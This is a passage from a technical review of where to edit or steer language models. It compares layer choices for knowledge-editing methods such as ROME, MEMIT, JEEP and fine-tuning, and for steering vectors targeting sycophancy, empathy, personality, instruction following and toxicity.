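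The advantage of lookup edits is clearest when the format of the question changes, and the evidence is weaker for ordinary rephrasing. On CounterFact, lookup edits had the best paraphrase scores in most comparisons, but editing randomly chosen components worked better when the researchers made the edits in successive batches. In another experiment, they switched weights off instead of training them and found no significant differences on paraphrases.

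Hase and colleagues' results don't conflict with this, because they measured whether the new answer became probable, while Guo and colleagues also tested whether the old fact was still accessible. The two studies may also have traced facts to different places. In Gemma-7B, Guo and colleagues' tracing scores were higher for later feed-forward layers, unlike the early site that Meng and colleagues found. In Gemma-2-9B, tracing did identify some of the lookup layers.

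It is also unclear whether analysing mechanisms to find the lookup stage works better than simply choosing low layers. For the sports facts, the lookup stage was a block of low layers close to the range that ROME and MEMIT edit by default. Guo and colleagues compared it with random feed-forward layers, but not with an equally large block of low layers chosen without any analysis. Their results do support low layers over high ones for edits that must hold in new formats.

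### When the old answer returns

Editing low layers does not by itself make an edit robust. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that edited models can pass the usual tests and still return to the old answer in some contexts, a failure they call superficial editing. They tested seven editing methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

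The worst results in Llama-3 came from PMET and AlphaEdit, which is related to MEMIT and restricts its weight changes to protect other facts. In one set of CounterFact cases, AlphaEdit had 100% edit success and 84% generalisation, but the old answer returned in 73% of the difficult contexts, compared with 70% for PMET. Xie and colleagues built the test from cases in which an edit had already reverted, so these figures don't estimate how often edits fail in normal use.

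Edits made with fine-tuning and MEND reverted less often than those made with ROME and MEMIT in most of the tests, but their locality was only 34% to 52%, compared with 83% to 87% for the other two methods. Some of their apparent robustness may therefore come from edits that affect too many inputs.

Xie and colleagues traced the problem to two places. At the subject's last token, the signal for the new answer was weaker than usual in the lower layers, for example layers 5–15 of 32 in Llama-3. The old answer overtook it only in higher layers, at the last token of the prompt, where certain attention heads (the parallel units of a layer's attention mechanism) added information about the old answer.

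To test whether these heads cause the failure, Xie and colleagues switched off the most prominent ones. In Llama-3 models edited with ROME, the old answer's probability fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, and the new answer's rose from 16.5% to 20.7%. The heads are therefore only part of the cause, since the old answer was still more likely. The six heads the researchers analysed in detail were in layers 23 to 31 of 32, far above the layers ROME edits.

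This fits Holmov and colleagues' view that ROME suppresses an old fact without erasing it. It also limits what we can conclude from Guo and colleagues' results. They fine-tuned whole feed-forward layers, which may remove more of the old fact than a rank-one change in the same region does.

### Editing low and high layers together

If later layers can restore the old answer, editing them as well might help. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2025) presents such a method, called JEEP. They argue that tracing is the wrong guide for choosing where to edit, because it shows where the model recalls the old answer, while an edit has to make the model produce a new one.

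Shi and colleagues used the logit lens to rank the old and new answers at every layer of the 32-layer LLaMA-7B for 10,000 prompts. In the low layers, the old answer rose in the ranking at the subject's last token, but the new one hardly did. In the middle layers, attention raised both answers at the end of the prompt, presumably because both suit the relation. At the start of the high layers, the old answer gained probability while the new one dropped back. The final layers made the predictions less concentrated, so they considered the early part of the high layers better for editing.

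JEEP changes feed-forward weights in both regions where the answers diverged. It finds two additions to the hidden states, δ_low at the subject's last token and δ_high at the last token of the prompt, by minimising

−log P(new answer) + penalties on the size of δ_low and δ_high + a penalty for changing the prediction at the subject

It optimises both additions together, so each can be adjusted to fit the other. It limits their size relative to the original hidden states, and allows a proportionally larger change in the low layers.

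The table shows the effect of each region after 10,000 simultaneous CounterFact edits in LLaMA-7B, in per cent.

| Layers edited | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| High only | 89.8 | 56.6 | 60.7 |
| Low only | 98.4 | 80.6 | 76.3 |
| Both, optimised separately | 98.2 | 83.3 | 72.5 |
| Both, optimised together (JEEP) | 99.8 | 85.4 | 75.7 |

JEEP's edit success came mostly from the low layers. When Shi and colleagues optimised the low-layer and high-layer additions together but applied only the low part, edit success was 95.4%, compared with 36.5% for only the high part. Adding the high layers raised generalisation by 4.8 points with almost no loss of locality, provided that JEEP optimised both additions together.

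The high-layer edit also acts at a different token, so depth alone doesn't explain the poor result for editing only high layers. Joint editing did not always generalise best. PMET, which edits only low layers, scored 86.2% on the same LLaMA-7B test and 92.8% in GPT-J, where JEEP scored 90.9%. JEEP had better locality in both cases. Its advantage was clearer on zsRE, where it scored 93.2% for generalisation in LLaMA-7B, compared with 89.5% for MEMIT and 86.4% for PMET. Shi and colleagues did not test whether joint edits prevent the old answer from returning in difficult contexts.

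### Facts whose location researchers know

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models in which a localisation method can be checked against the true location of a fact, which is impossible in an ordinary model. They trained OLMo models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group's details could change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, so the new information had to be in those weights.

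They then tried to remove half of the groups with AlphaEdit and two methods designed for unlearning, and scored how well each method's changes matched the right weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of the three scored 0.515, even though it suppressed the information well. A simple method that was given the right weights to change scored 0.915, and the model it edited leaked the fewest addresses after further training on other people's details. For phone and driver's licence numbers, however, the best of the three existing methods resisted recovery as well as the simple one.

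Knowing the true location of information can therefore help to erase it, even though tracing did not help Hase and colleagues to erase facts. But the locations in this experiment are individual weights scattered across most of the model, so the result gives no reason to prefer one layer to another. Boglioni and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary models may not store information so locally.

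Causal tracing averaged over many facts suggests a token and a rough region to try editing, but it can miss much of the range where edits work. For a single fact, it predicts almost nothing about whether an edit will succeed or generalise. Finding the lookup stage is more useful for predicting whether an old fact will stay hidden when the format changes. Neither method can replace testing edits at several layers when the edits need to generalise to rephrased prompts.

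## Fine-tuning a single layer

In GPT-J, rank-one edits at a subject's name generalise worse in higher layers, perhaps partly because the stored key matches rephrased prompts less well there. Fine-tuning has no stored key, and the weights it changes act on every token of every prompt. Fine-tuning different layers separately therefore shows whether depth still matters without a key. Yang and colleagues did this on three models in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, after correcting a problem in how editing studies usually fine-tune.

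### Training on all the edits in repeated passes

Editing studies usually train a model on one fact until it has learned it, then move on to the next without returning to the first. Yang and colleagues call this depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first. It makes several passes through the whole set of edits, changing the weights a little for each one.

They compared depth-first and breadth-first training on 1,000 zsRE edits in Llama-3-8B, divided into five groups of 200. After depth-first training, the model gave the new answer for 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first, because later edits had overwritten earlier ones. After five breadth-first passes, it did so for 97% to 99% of every group.

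The table shows the effect on all three models, in per cent. The first figure in each cell is for depth-first training and the second for breadth-first. "General abilities" is an average over five benchmarks, including school mathematics, general knowledge and translation.

| Model | Edit success | Generalisation | General abilities | Abilities before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.3 / 99.7 | 67.2 / 91.8 | 28.3 / 39.3 | 57.3 |
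| Mistral-7B | 41.1 / 100.0 | 24.6 / 83.5 | 18.1 / 15.6 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7 / 99.8 | 34.6 / 77.6 | 25.4 / 34.3 | 58.5 |

With repeated passes, the models no longer forgot earlier edits, but they still lost much of their general ability. These runs updated the weights after every edit. Averaging the updates over larger batches preserved far more ability and reduced this method's generalisation only slightly.

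The training procedure can therefore reverse a conclusion about fine-tuning. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues had found that the same method worked best with one edit per batch and got much worse with larger batches. Another common baseline, FT-L, trains only on the last token of the answer, and its edit success stayed below 1% under either procedure. Older layer comparisons also need caution, because if later edits overwrite earlier ones more in some layers than in others, a layer sweep with depth-first training measures forgetting as well as generalisation.

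Breadth-first training is less convenient when corrections arrive one by one, since the editor has to keep the earlier edits and train on them again. Yang and colleagues suggest retraining after each new edit, or collecting edits into small groups first.

### A sweep over every layer of three models

For the layer study, Yang and colleagues trained one location at a time on 1,000 zsRE edits. Each layer had five possible locations: the whole layer, its attention part, its feed-forward part, and each of the two feed-forward matrices. The up-projection matrix contains the keys of the layer's neurons, and the down-projection matrix contains their values. To save computation, Yang and colleagues measured general abilities on only three of the five benchmarks.

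Edit success was nearly perfect almost everywhere. Training only the down-projection gave the most consistent results, while training a whole layer, or its entire attention or feed-forward part, occasionally did worse at particular layers. Low layers are therefore trainable in these models, unlike layers 0 and 1 of BART's six-layer decoder in the patching experiment.

Generalisation varied much more with depth, and in a similar way in all three models. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B have 32 layers and Qwen2.5-7B has 28. Generalisation was highest at about layers 3 to 8, declined through the middle layers, rose to a smaller peak at about layers 20 to 25, and fell again towards the output. Training a whole layer or its whole feed-forward part generalised better than training a single matrix.

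General abilities also had an early and a late peak, but the late one was higher. On these abilities, training single matrices worked better than training larger parts of the layer. Choosing how much of a layer to train thus involves the same trade-off as choosing which layer to train.

Yang and colleagues don't explain why generalisation has two peaks. It may be because fine-tuning can change an answer at two places in the prompt. In GPT-J, edits at the subject's name work well at layer 5 of 28, and edits at the last token of the relation work at layer 18. The two peaks are at roughly similar depths to these layers, and a fine-tuned layer acts at both tokens. Researchers could test this by using the new weights only at the subject's name, or only at the end of the prompt, and checking which peak remains.

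### Why they chose late layers for two of the models

From the sweep, Yang and colleagues chose these locations, counting layers from 0:

| Model | Part trained | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Down-projection | 22 of 32 |
| Mistral-7B | Whole layer | 23 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Down-projection | 6 of 28 |

Two of the three layers are in the upper part of the model because editing there better preserved general abilities, not because upper layers generalised better. Edit success was high at nearly every layer, so the researchers had to prioritise either generalisation or general abilities. They chose general abilities, arguing that an edit must not damage the rest of the model, whereas extra training examples can improve generalisation later. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the early layers gave the best overall results, they chose an early layer.

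They tested the argument about extra examples with 3,000 CounterFact edits. For each edit, they added five versions of the prompt with random text in front. Generalisation rose from 33.2% to 50.9% in Llama-3-8B, from 39.5% to 49.7% in Mistral-7B and from 11.8% to 44.9% in Qwen2.5-7B, while general abilities changed by less than one point. However, the CounterFact test prompts they describe also put unrelated text before the original question, so the gain might be smaller on prompts that reword the question.

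The very low starting figure for Qwen2.5-7B also shows that an early layer doesn't guarantee good generalisation. The three models differ in too many ways to attribute that figure to the layer.

The sweep also does not show how the choice of layer affects locality, because Yang and colleagues replaced the usual locality score with benchmarks of general abilities such as translation and arithmetic. A model could pass all of them and still wrongly place the Turkish Red Crescent in Glasgow after an edit to Gazi University. Editing late layers may therefore be best for preserving general abilities but not for protecting neighbouring facts.

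### One layer compared with the whole model

Yang and colleagues call the resulting method LocFT-BF, for localised fine-tuning with a breadth-first pipeline. After 3,000 zsRE edits, about 99% of edits succeeded in all three models when they generated answers freely. The best competing method reached 67% in Llama-3-8B, 40% in Mistral-7B and 55% in Qwen2.5-7B. With 100,000 edits in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, edit success was 99.8% and generalisation 57.6%, while the score for general abilities fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

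The exact layer seems to matter less among the early layers. In the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B, generalisation on 1,000 zsRE edits was 78.8% when fine-tuning layer 6 and 77.9% when fine-tuning layer 11, which is at the same relative depth as layer 6 in a 28-layer model.

They also trained every weight in the model, using the same software library for both methods, to measure how much restricting training to one location reduces performance. Each cell below gives generalisation, then general abilities, after 3,000 edits.

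| Model and dataset | Whole model | One location |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, zsRE | 87.6 / 40.4 | 79.1 / 56.0 |
| Mistral-7B, zsRE | 87.4 / 16.1 | 71.4 / 41.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, zsRE | 84.7 / 59.1 | 75.7 / 60.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, CounterFact | 95.1 / 31.5 | 71.5 / 56.6 |
| Mistral-7B, CounterFact | 95.7 / 15.6 | 58.6 / 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact | 76.2 / 53.5 | 41.8 / 59.3 |

Training the whole model always generalised better, but it badly damaged Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Yang and colleagues conclude that it is too destructive for practical use. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B don't fully support this. After whole-model training on zsRE, Qwen's general ability score was slightly above its unedited score of 58.5. On CounterFact, whole-model training generalised 34 points better than training the single location, with a loss of about 6 points in general ability.

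The library also changed the results for the single location. When LocFT-BF edited the same layer of Llama-3-8B on CounterFact, it generalised to 71.5% of rephrased prompts in the library and 33.2% in the original code. Yang and colleagues attribute such differences to details like whether the loss is averaged over tokens or over examples. Because these details can change generalisation by 38 percentage points, layers can only be compared within one implementation.

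A single layer may also have too little capacity for larger bodies of knowledge. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) tests down-projections at layers 2, 4, 6, 8, 16 and 24 of a 32-layer model, with three learning rates for each. The best combination did better than the untrained model on three specialised collections of text but worse than ordinary fine-tuning on all three.

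### Early evidence from BERT

Fine-tuning one layer to change facts predates ROME and Transformer-Patcher. *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) tested it on BERT-Base, which has 12 layers, and BERT-Large, which has 24. The paper calls the layers blocks and numbers them from 0.

In one of their examples, a Wikipedia sentence introduces Natalie Lowe as a professional dancer from a city whose name is left blank. They changed the expected answer from Sydney to another birthplace, such as London, and trained on that sentence. They tested on a different sentence, "Natalie Lowe was born in" followed by a blank. Their accuracy on changed facts therefore measures something closer to generalisation than to edit success.

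Without any limit on training, accuracy on the other facts collapsed, usually to around 1% or less. Zhu and colleagues therefore allowed each weight to move by at most δ from its original value:

minimise the loss on the changed facts, subject to |θ_i − θ_i⁰| ≤ δ for every weight i

Here θ_i⁰ is the original value of weight θ_i. After each training step, they moved any weight that had gone too far back to the limit. In layer 0 of BERT-Base, with 32 changed facts, a larger δ had these effects:

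| δ | Accuracy on changed facts | Accuracy on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.6 | 27.8 |
| 0.002 | 58.1 | 23.5 |
| 0.004 | 71.3 | 17.7 |

To compare layers, they chose the δ that gave the highest average of the two accuracies. The best layer depended on the model's earlier training. For the BERT in the figures above, which had not been trained on the dataset, layer 0 was the best of the layers they tried. When they first trained BERT-Base on the original facts, layer 11 was best for changing 32 of them, with 77.8% accuracy on the changed facts and 43.4% on the others.

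It also depended on the number of edits. As they changed more facts in the models trained on the dataset, the best layer moved from the last to the first in both sizes of BERT. These are the results for 512 changed facts in BERT-Base:

| Layer trained | Accuracy on changed facts | Accuracy on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 72.9 | 21.1 |
| 5 of 12 | 71.1 | 16.2 |
| 11 of 12 | 69.9 | 14.7 |

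Layer 0 beat layer 11 by 3.0 points on the changed facts and by 6.4 points on the unchanged facts, so most of its advantage came from preserving existing knowledge. Zhu and colleagues compared only three individual layers of BERT-Base, so they could not have seen two peaks like those in the larger decoders. Their results show that a layer chosen using a few dozen edits may be the wrong one for several hundred edits.

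### Rank-one edits in every layer of Llama-3

Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, also tested all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B, but with ROME and MEMIT instead of fine-tuning. At each layer, they made 1,000 CounterFact edits separately, so each edited model contained only one new fact. Layer 1, counting from 0, had the best combined score. ROME at that layer had 100% edit success, 98.1% generalisation and 85.7% locality.

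They found a similar result in Llama-2-7B, for which earlier work had recommended layer 5. In both their sweep and the fine-tuning sweep in Llama-3-8B, edits generalised better in the lower quarter of the model, although the methods, datasets and numbers of edits differ.

Yoon and colleagues then tested layer 1 with batches of up to 4,096 simultaneous edits. Most scores fell as the batches grew, and locality fell furthest. They did not repeat the layer sweep with large batches, so it is unclear whether layer 1 would still be the best.

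### Masked diffusion models

Park and Jo used MEMIT to edit different sets of four adjacent layers. Edit success and generalisation were best when they edited layers 4–7 of 32 in the masked diffusion model LLaDA and layers 1–4 of 32 in Llama-3-8B.

They tested three more diffusion models with 100 CounterFact edits each. The table gives generalisation in per cent.

| Layers edited | LLaDA-1.5 (32 layers) | DiffuLLaMA (32 layers) | DiffuGPT-m (24 layers) |
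|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 48 | 57 | 41 |
| 2–5 | 57 | 67 | 46 |
| 4–7 | 59 | 58 | 51 |
| 6–9 | 56 | 47 | 52 |
| 8–11 | 53 | 42 | 39 |

In each model, generalisation peaked a little above the lowest layers. With 100 edits, differences of a few points could be chance, but the drop from 67% to 42% in DiffuLLaMA is too large to be chance. None of these three tests went above layer 11, so they can't rule out a second peak higher up.

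Park and Jo compared fine-tuning with MEMIT in LLaDA, but did not test fine-tuning at different layers. After 500 CounterFact edits, fine-tuning with limited weight changes had 99% edit success but only 28% generalisation, compared with 91% and 56% for MEMIT. They interpret fine-tuning's low generalisation as overfitting to the wording of the edit.

The training prompts may explain part of the gap. MEMIT optimises each edit over several prompts with random openings, and Park and Jo don't mention giving fine-tuning the same prompts. In Llama-3-8B, LocFT-BF also generalised worse than MEMIT on CounterFact when trained on the plain prompt alone (33.2% against 48.5%), but it reached 50.9% when the random openings were added.

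### The last layers of a multimodal model

A model that answers questions about images allows a harder test than rephrasing. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* measures fine-grained generalisation with questions about the edited image that are logically related to the new fact but don't just restate it. The editor works like MEND. The table includes the last three layers, layers chosen by causal tracing, and layers chosen separately for each input.

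| Layers edited | Ordinary rephrasings | Fine-grained generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Last three | 93.09 | 70.90 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 93.33 | 75.01 |
| Chosen separately for each input | 91.09 | 76.25 |

The last three layers did worst on the related questions, but they beat the layers chosen for each input on ordinary rephrasings, so testing only on rephrasings would not have revealed their weakness.

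The paper's caption gives the model as Gemma 3, but this is probably a mistake. The figures for the last three layers are identical to the paper's MEND results for InternVL3.5-8B, while MEND's fine-grained score in Gemma 3 is 47.00. The method that chooses layers for each input chooses only from the upper half of the model. Its result is therefore evidence for editing other upper layers rather than the last three, but doesn't show how low layers compare.

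In the same experiments, after fine-tuning of the last layers (33–35 of 36), InternVL3.5-8B gave the new answer to every ordinary rephrasing but answered only 26% of the related questions correctly. After MEND edited the same three layers, the model answered 70.90% of them correctly. The choice of editing method therefore changed accuracy on the related questions by about 45 percentage points, compared with about 5 for the way of choosing layers.

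## Editing tone, instruction following and other general behaviour

An edit to a fact has a subject to recognise and a particular answer to produce. Flattery, warmth and obedience to instructions can appear in the reply to almost any prompt, so there is no subject name to take a key from and no single token whose probability measures success. An edit to such behaviour generalises if it holds on prompts unlike those used to make it.

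### Making a steering vector

Researchers usually change such behaviour with a steering vector. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, made one for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Each of their 450 items contains a short biography that states an opinion, a question about it, and two options, A and B, one of which agrees with the user. They ran the model on each item twice, once with each letter as the answer, and recorded the hidden state at the letter after layer l. The vector is the average difference:

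v_l = average of (h_l with the agreeing letter − h_l with the other letter)

The biography and question are the same in both runs, so the difference between the runs comes only from the answer. The agreeing letter is A in exactly half the items, so averaging the differences cancels any preference for A. For example, if two items give the differences (3, 1) and (1, −1), their average is (2, 0), which keeps only what the items have in common.

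The researchers then add it at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α should make the model more sycophantic and a negative one less so. The right size for α varies widely. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) scales every vector to length 1 and then uses an α of 2,000 for Gemma but 200 for Qwen. Hidden states also differ in size between layers, so a sweep with one fixed α doesn't test every layer at equal strength. Yang and colleagues allow for this by scaling α at each layer by the spread of the recorded hidden states along v.

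### Steering every token at once

Both studies add the vector at every token, including prompt tokens. According to Huang and colleagues' argument about editing low layers, this should be a major disadvantage for steering there.

The sycophancy experiments show little sign of such damage. When Yang and colleagues steered layers 3 and 6 of three models with 32 or 36 layers, the coherence of the replies never fell below 89 out of 100, compared with about 92 without steering. The vectors also had almost no effect on sycophancy at those layers. At layer 15, random vectors of the same size as the sycophancy vector changed the average sycophancy score by at most four points in each model. At these strengths, the direction of the change mattered far more than the number of tokens it reached.

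As a side effect, steering the prompt strongly biased SmolLM3-3B towards one letter in multiple-choice questions, regardless of which option agreed with the user. Steering only the reply tokens removed this bias.

### Instruction following

In *Sparse Activation Editing for Reliable Instruction Following in Narratives*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model keeps to the rules of a story when a user tries to break them, for instance by introducing magic into a realistic plot. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Ideally, each number represents one recognisable feature. They looked for the features that best distinguish stories that follow an instruction from stories that violate it, then searched for the best amount to add to each.

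The edit is close to ordinary steering. The autoencoder turns the list of features z back into a hidden state with Wz + b, so adding λ to z adds the fixed vector Wλ to that hidden state.

The table gives the share of replies that followed the instruction in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B.

| Layer edited | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.340 |
| 5 of 32 | 0.727 |
| 10 of 32 | 0.453 |
| 15 of 32 | 0.860 |
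| 20 of 32 | 0.780 |
| 25 of 32 | 0.753 |

The best layer is 47% of the way up, but success doesn't rise steadily up to that point. Layer 5 beat layer 10 by 27 points and nearly matched layer 25. This doesn't fit Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that early layers do poorly. All of these figures are consistent with a test of 150 examples. If the test was that size, the dip at layer 10 is too large to be due to chance, but layer 15's lead over layer 20 could be.

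The dip may come more from the method than from the layer, since each layer needs its own autoencoder, features and search for the right amounts. Replacing the search with a fixed addition lowered success in Llama from 0.860 to 0.773, and choosing the features from the last token of the text instead of an added keyword lowered it to 0.673. One unlucky choice at layer 10 could therefore account for much of that layer's poor result.

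*Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models* (2025) steers the decoder of FLAN-T5, an encoder-decoder model like BART, on examples in which an instruction conflicts with a memorised ending. In FLAN-T5-Large, steering worked best at layer 10 of 24, or 42% of the depth, and was ineffective in the final layers. An encoder-decoder architecture alone therefore can't explain why patches to BART's decoder generalised best in the last layer.

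*Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) reports that when the prompt already asked Gemma 2 2B, a decoder-only model, for JSON, steering its later layers made it follow the request less often and lowered the quality of its text.

### Sycophancy

To find the best layer for sycophancy, Yang and colleagues wrote vectors into every third layer, starting at layer 3 (numbered from 0). They tested the vectors on 20 new prompts that asked for approval of a weak opinion, poor work, a false belief or a bad plan. In one prompt, a user had bet money that the Sahara is the largest desert on Earth and wanted to hear that the bet was safe. Another language model scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The table shows the largest increase in this score at any of three strengths.

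| Layer | SmolLM3-3B (36 layers) | OLMo 3 7B (32 layers) | Tülu 3 8B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 8.5 |
| 12 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 20.2 |
| 15 | 26.5 | 7.2 | 27.0 |
| 18 | 17.5 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| 24 | 11.5 | −2.8 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 3.0 | −4.2 | 4.0 |

Layer 15 was best in all three models, which is 42% of the way through SmolLM3 and 47% of the way through the others. The vector came from multiple-choice questions, so its effect carried over to a very different kind of prompt. Because there were only 20 prompts, the two largest increases have standard errors of about 7 points, and layers 12 and 15 of Tülu may be equally good. The drop towards the first and last layers of SmolLM3 and Tülu is much clearer.

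Other layers can work best on multiple-choice tests. Yang and colleagues found that layer 28 of 32 in Tülu was the best for both raising and lowering sycophancy on such questions. On the open-ended prompts, the nearest layers they tested, 27 and 30, raised sycophancy by only 1.5 and 4.0 points.

This difference may explain a conflicting result. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) compares layers 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28 in several 32-layer models and finds that layer 24 or 28 reduces sycophancy most in each. The models had to answer with a single letter, and editing a late layer can change a letter's score directly. The 72 questions used to choose the layer were also among the 285 in the final evaluation, so the result is weaker evidence about new prompts. Earlier, *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024)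 tested eight layers between 0 and 31 and found layers 10 and 15 most effective for sycophancy and four other traits.

### Empathy and personality

Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, divided empathetic tone into three parts: acknowledging feelings, showing understanding of the situation, and asking questions that invite the person to say more. For each part, they built a vector by subtracting the average hidden state of 100 responses that lacked that part from the average of 100 that had it. They added the vector only at the newest token during generation, and tested every fourth layer on 200 posts from people seeking support.

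Steering at layer 15 raised the intended score for all three parts in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Layer 15 is at 47% of the depth in the first two models, which have 32 layers, and 54% in Qwen, which has 28. Steering at later layers worked in some models but not others, and the final layer was unstable. The vectors for acknowledging feelings partly carried over to a second dataset of conversations.

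These effects were less selective than a good factual edit. In Llama, the vector for asking questions raised the question-asking score by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 2, but lowered the score for acknowledging feelings by 0.23. With GPT-5-mini as a second judge, the increase in question-asking was only 0.27, and the vector for showing understanding produced no improvement in Qwen. Part of the measured effect may therefore be specific to the classifier that first scored the replies.

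Steering for personality traits worked best at a later layer. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a test of different layers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28, using ten vectors, one for each end of five personality dimensions. Without steering, the average trait score on held-out questions was about 49. Steering at layer 5 had almost no effect, with a score of 50.5. The score rose to 53.0 at layer 10, 56.9 at layer 15 and 71.4 at layer 20, which is 71% of the way up, then fell to 56.7 at layer 25.

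One trait, carelessness, accounts for nearly half of layer 20's lead over layer 15. It scored 84.4 at layer 20 but below 18 at the other four layers. The sweep also used an α of 1 throughout, and strength can matter as much as depth. In a separate test, doubling α raised the score for nervousness from 46 to 97, while no layer in the sweep scored above 46. A stronger vector at layer 15 might have closed much of the gap.

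*Steering at the Source* (2026) offers a possible reason for the sharp peak. The directions that represent personas change at one particular layer and then stay stable up to the output. Steering the attention output alone could strongly amplify most traits only at that layer, which was layer 20 in a Qwen model and layer 14 in a Llama model.

### Editing weights to reduce toxic output

Editing a model's weights can also change its general behaviour, without adding a step when the model runs. In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) developed ProFS, a weight edit designed to make models produce less toxic text.

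They began with 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic passages. At each layer to be edited, they subtracted the vector for the non-toxic passage from the vector for the toxic one. They then removed the direction that mainly represents common words and used singular value decomposition to find the few directions, v_1 to v_k, that account for most of the remaining differences. The edit removes these directions from the feed-forward layer's second weight matrix:

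W_new = (I − P)W, where P = v_1v_1ᵀ + … + v_kv_kᵀ

If the only toxic direction is (1, 0), an output of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The layer can no longer output anything along that direction, whatever the prompt. Removing common words from the differences first is essential, because without that step the model produced nonsense, although toxicity fell further.

Uppaal and colleagues edited different ranges of layers in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. They tested the edited models on a separate set of prompts known to provoke toxic replies. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Lower is better in both columns.

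| Layers edited, out of 24 | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 29.7 |
| 1–10 | 74.6 | 38.4 |
| 5–15 | 44.8 | 30.1 |
| 10–20 | 32.0 | 30.4 |
| 15–24 | 26.8 | 32.5 |
| 1–24 | 49.8 | 46.3 |

Editing the upper layers, from 63% of the depth to the top, reduced toxicity most, and the effect held on new prompts. It raised perplexity slightly more than editing the middle ranges did. Editing the lowest layers made the model more toxic and worse at predicting text. Editing all 24 layers was no better than leaving the model alone, even though it included the ten layers that worked best.

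Uppaal and colleagues chose upper layers because of earlier evidence that these hold more meaning, but the number of unedited layers above the edit could also explain the result. An edited layer can't write along the toxic direction, but unedited layers above it still can. An edit to layers 5–15 leaves nine later layers that could put the toxic content back, while an edit to layers 15–24 leaves none. Because the sweep edited about ten layers at a time, it can't separate this effect from a difference in what the layers represent.

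Training against toxicity shows a similar pattern. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) found that direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, generally produced the largest shift away from toxicity in the later layers, though this was less clear in Gemma-2-2B. The study measured the shift along a direction learned at the last layer, which may have made the later layers look more important.

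### Why middle layers often work

The usual explanation for the success of middle layers is that the model has already represented the concept by then, and enough layers remain to act on the change. The FLAN-T5 study describes the middle layers as informative "but not yet committed" to an output. This explanation fits the sycophancy sweep, where edits to the bottom and top layers worked badly, and the evidence that middle layers represent meaning well.

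Steering at low layers may fail partly because of how researchers make the vectors. At layer 3, the hidden state at the letter A may contain little information about whether A agrees with the user. Averaging over equal numbers of As and Bs would then leave a vector that has almost nothing to do with agreement. Sinii and colleagues trained their vectors instead, and these often worked in the lower half of a model. Training a sycophancy vector at layer 3 would show whether low layers are hard to steer or averaging just doesn't produce a good vector there.

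Some evidence from the top layers supports the second part of the explanation. Persona directions stay stable up to the output, yet steering Qwen at layer 25 of 28 worked much less well than at layer 20. The concept was probably still represented at layer 25, but few layers were left to use it. The fixed α makes this comparison uncertain too.

Steering can fail at a layer even when a probe can recover the answer there and many layers remain. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested steering in the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B on questions with single-token answers, such as which country has Paris as its capital. Steering at layer 15 had no effect, even though a trained probe could recover most of the answers there and ten layers remained. Steering worked only in late layers, such as layer 22, where the logit lens could also recover the answer.

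Billa argues that a steering vector works when the model's output matrix maps it to the intended token. Across Gemma's layers, logit lens accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.87 with the steering effect. But both rise towards the output, and the correlation fell to about 0.5 after controlling for depth.

The type of output may explain much of the disagreement. When one token decides the result, as in Billa's test or a multiple-choice question, a late layer can raise that token's score directly. Tone affects word choice throughout a reply, so later layers are probably needed to turn the vector into suitable words at each position. Toxicity is closer to the first case if its score depends largely on a few offensive words. The FLAN-T5 result doesn't fit this explanation well, because the task was to replace a memorised ending with a specific alternative, and editing the final layers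 still failed.

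## Methods for choosing the layer

The best layer ranged from layer 1 of 32 for ROME in Llama-3-8B to the last of six decoder layers for patches in BART. Anyone editing a new model therefore has to choose a layer for that model and that kind of edit.

### Copied defaults and full sweeps

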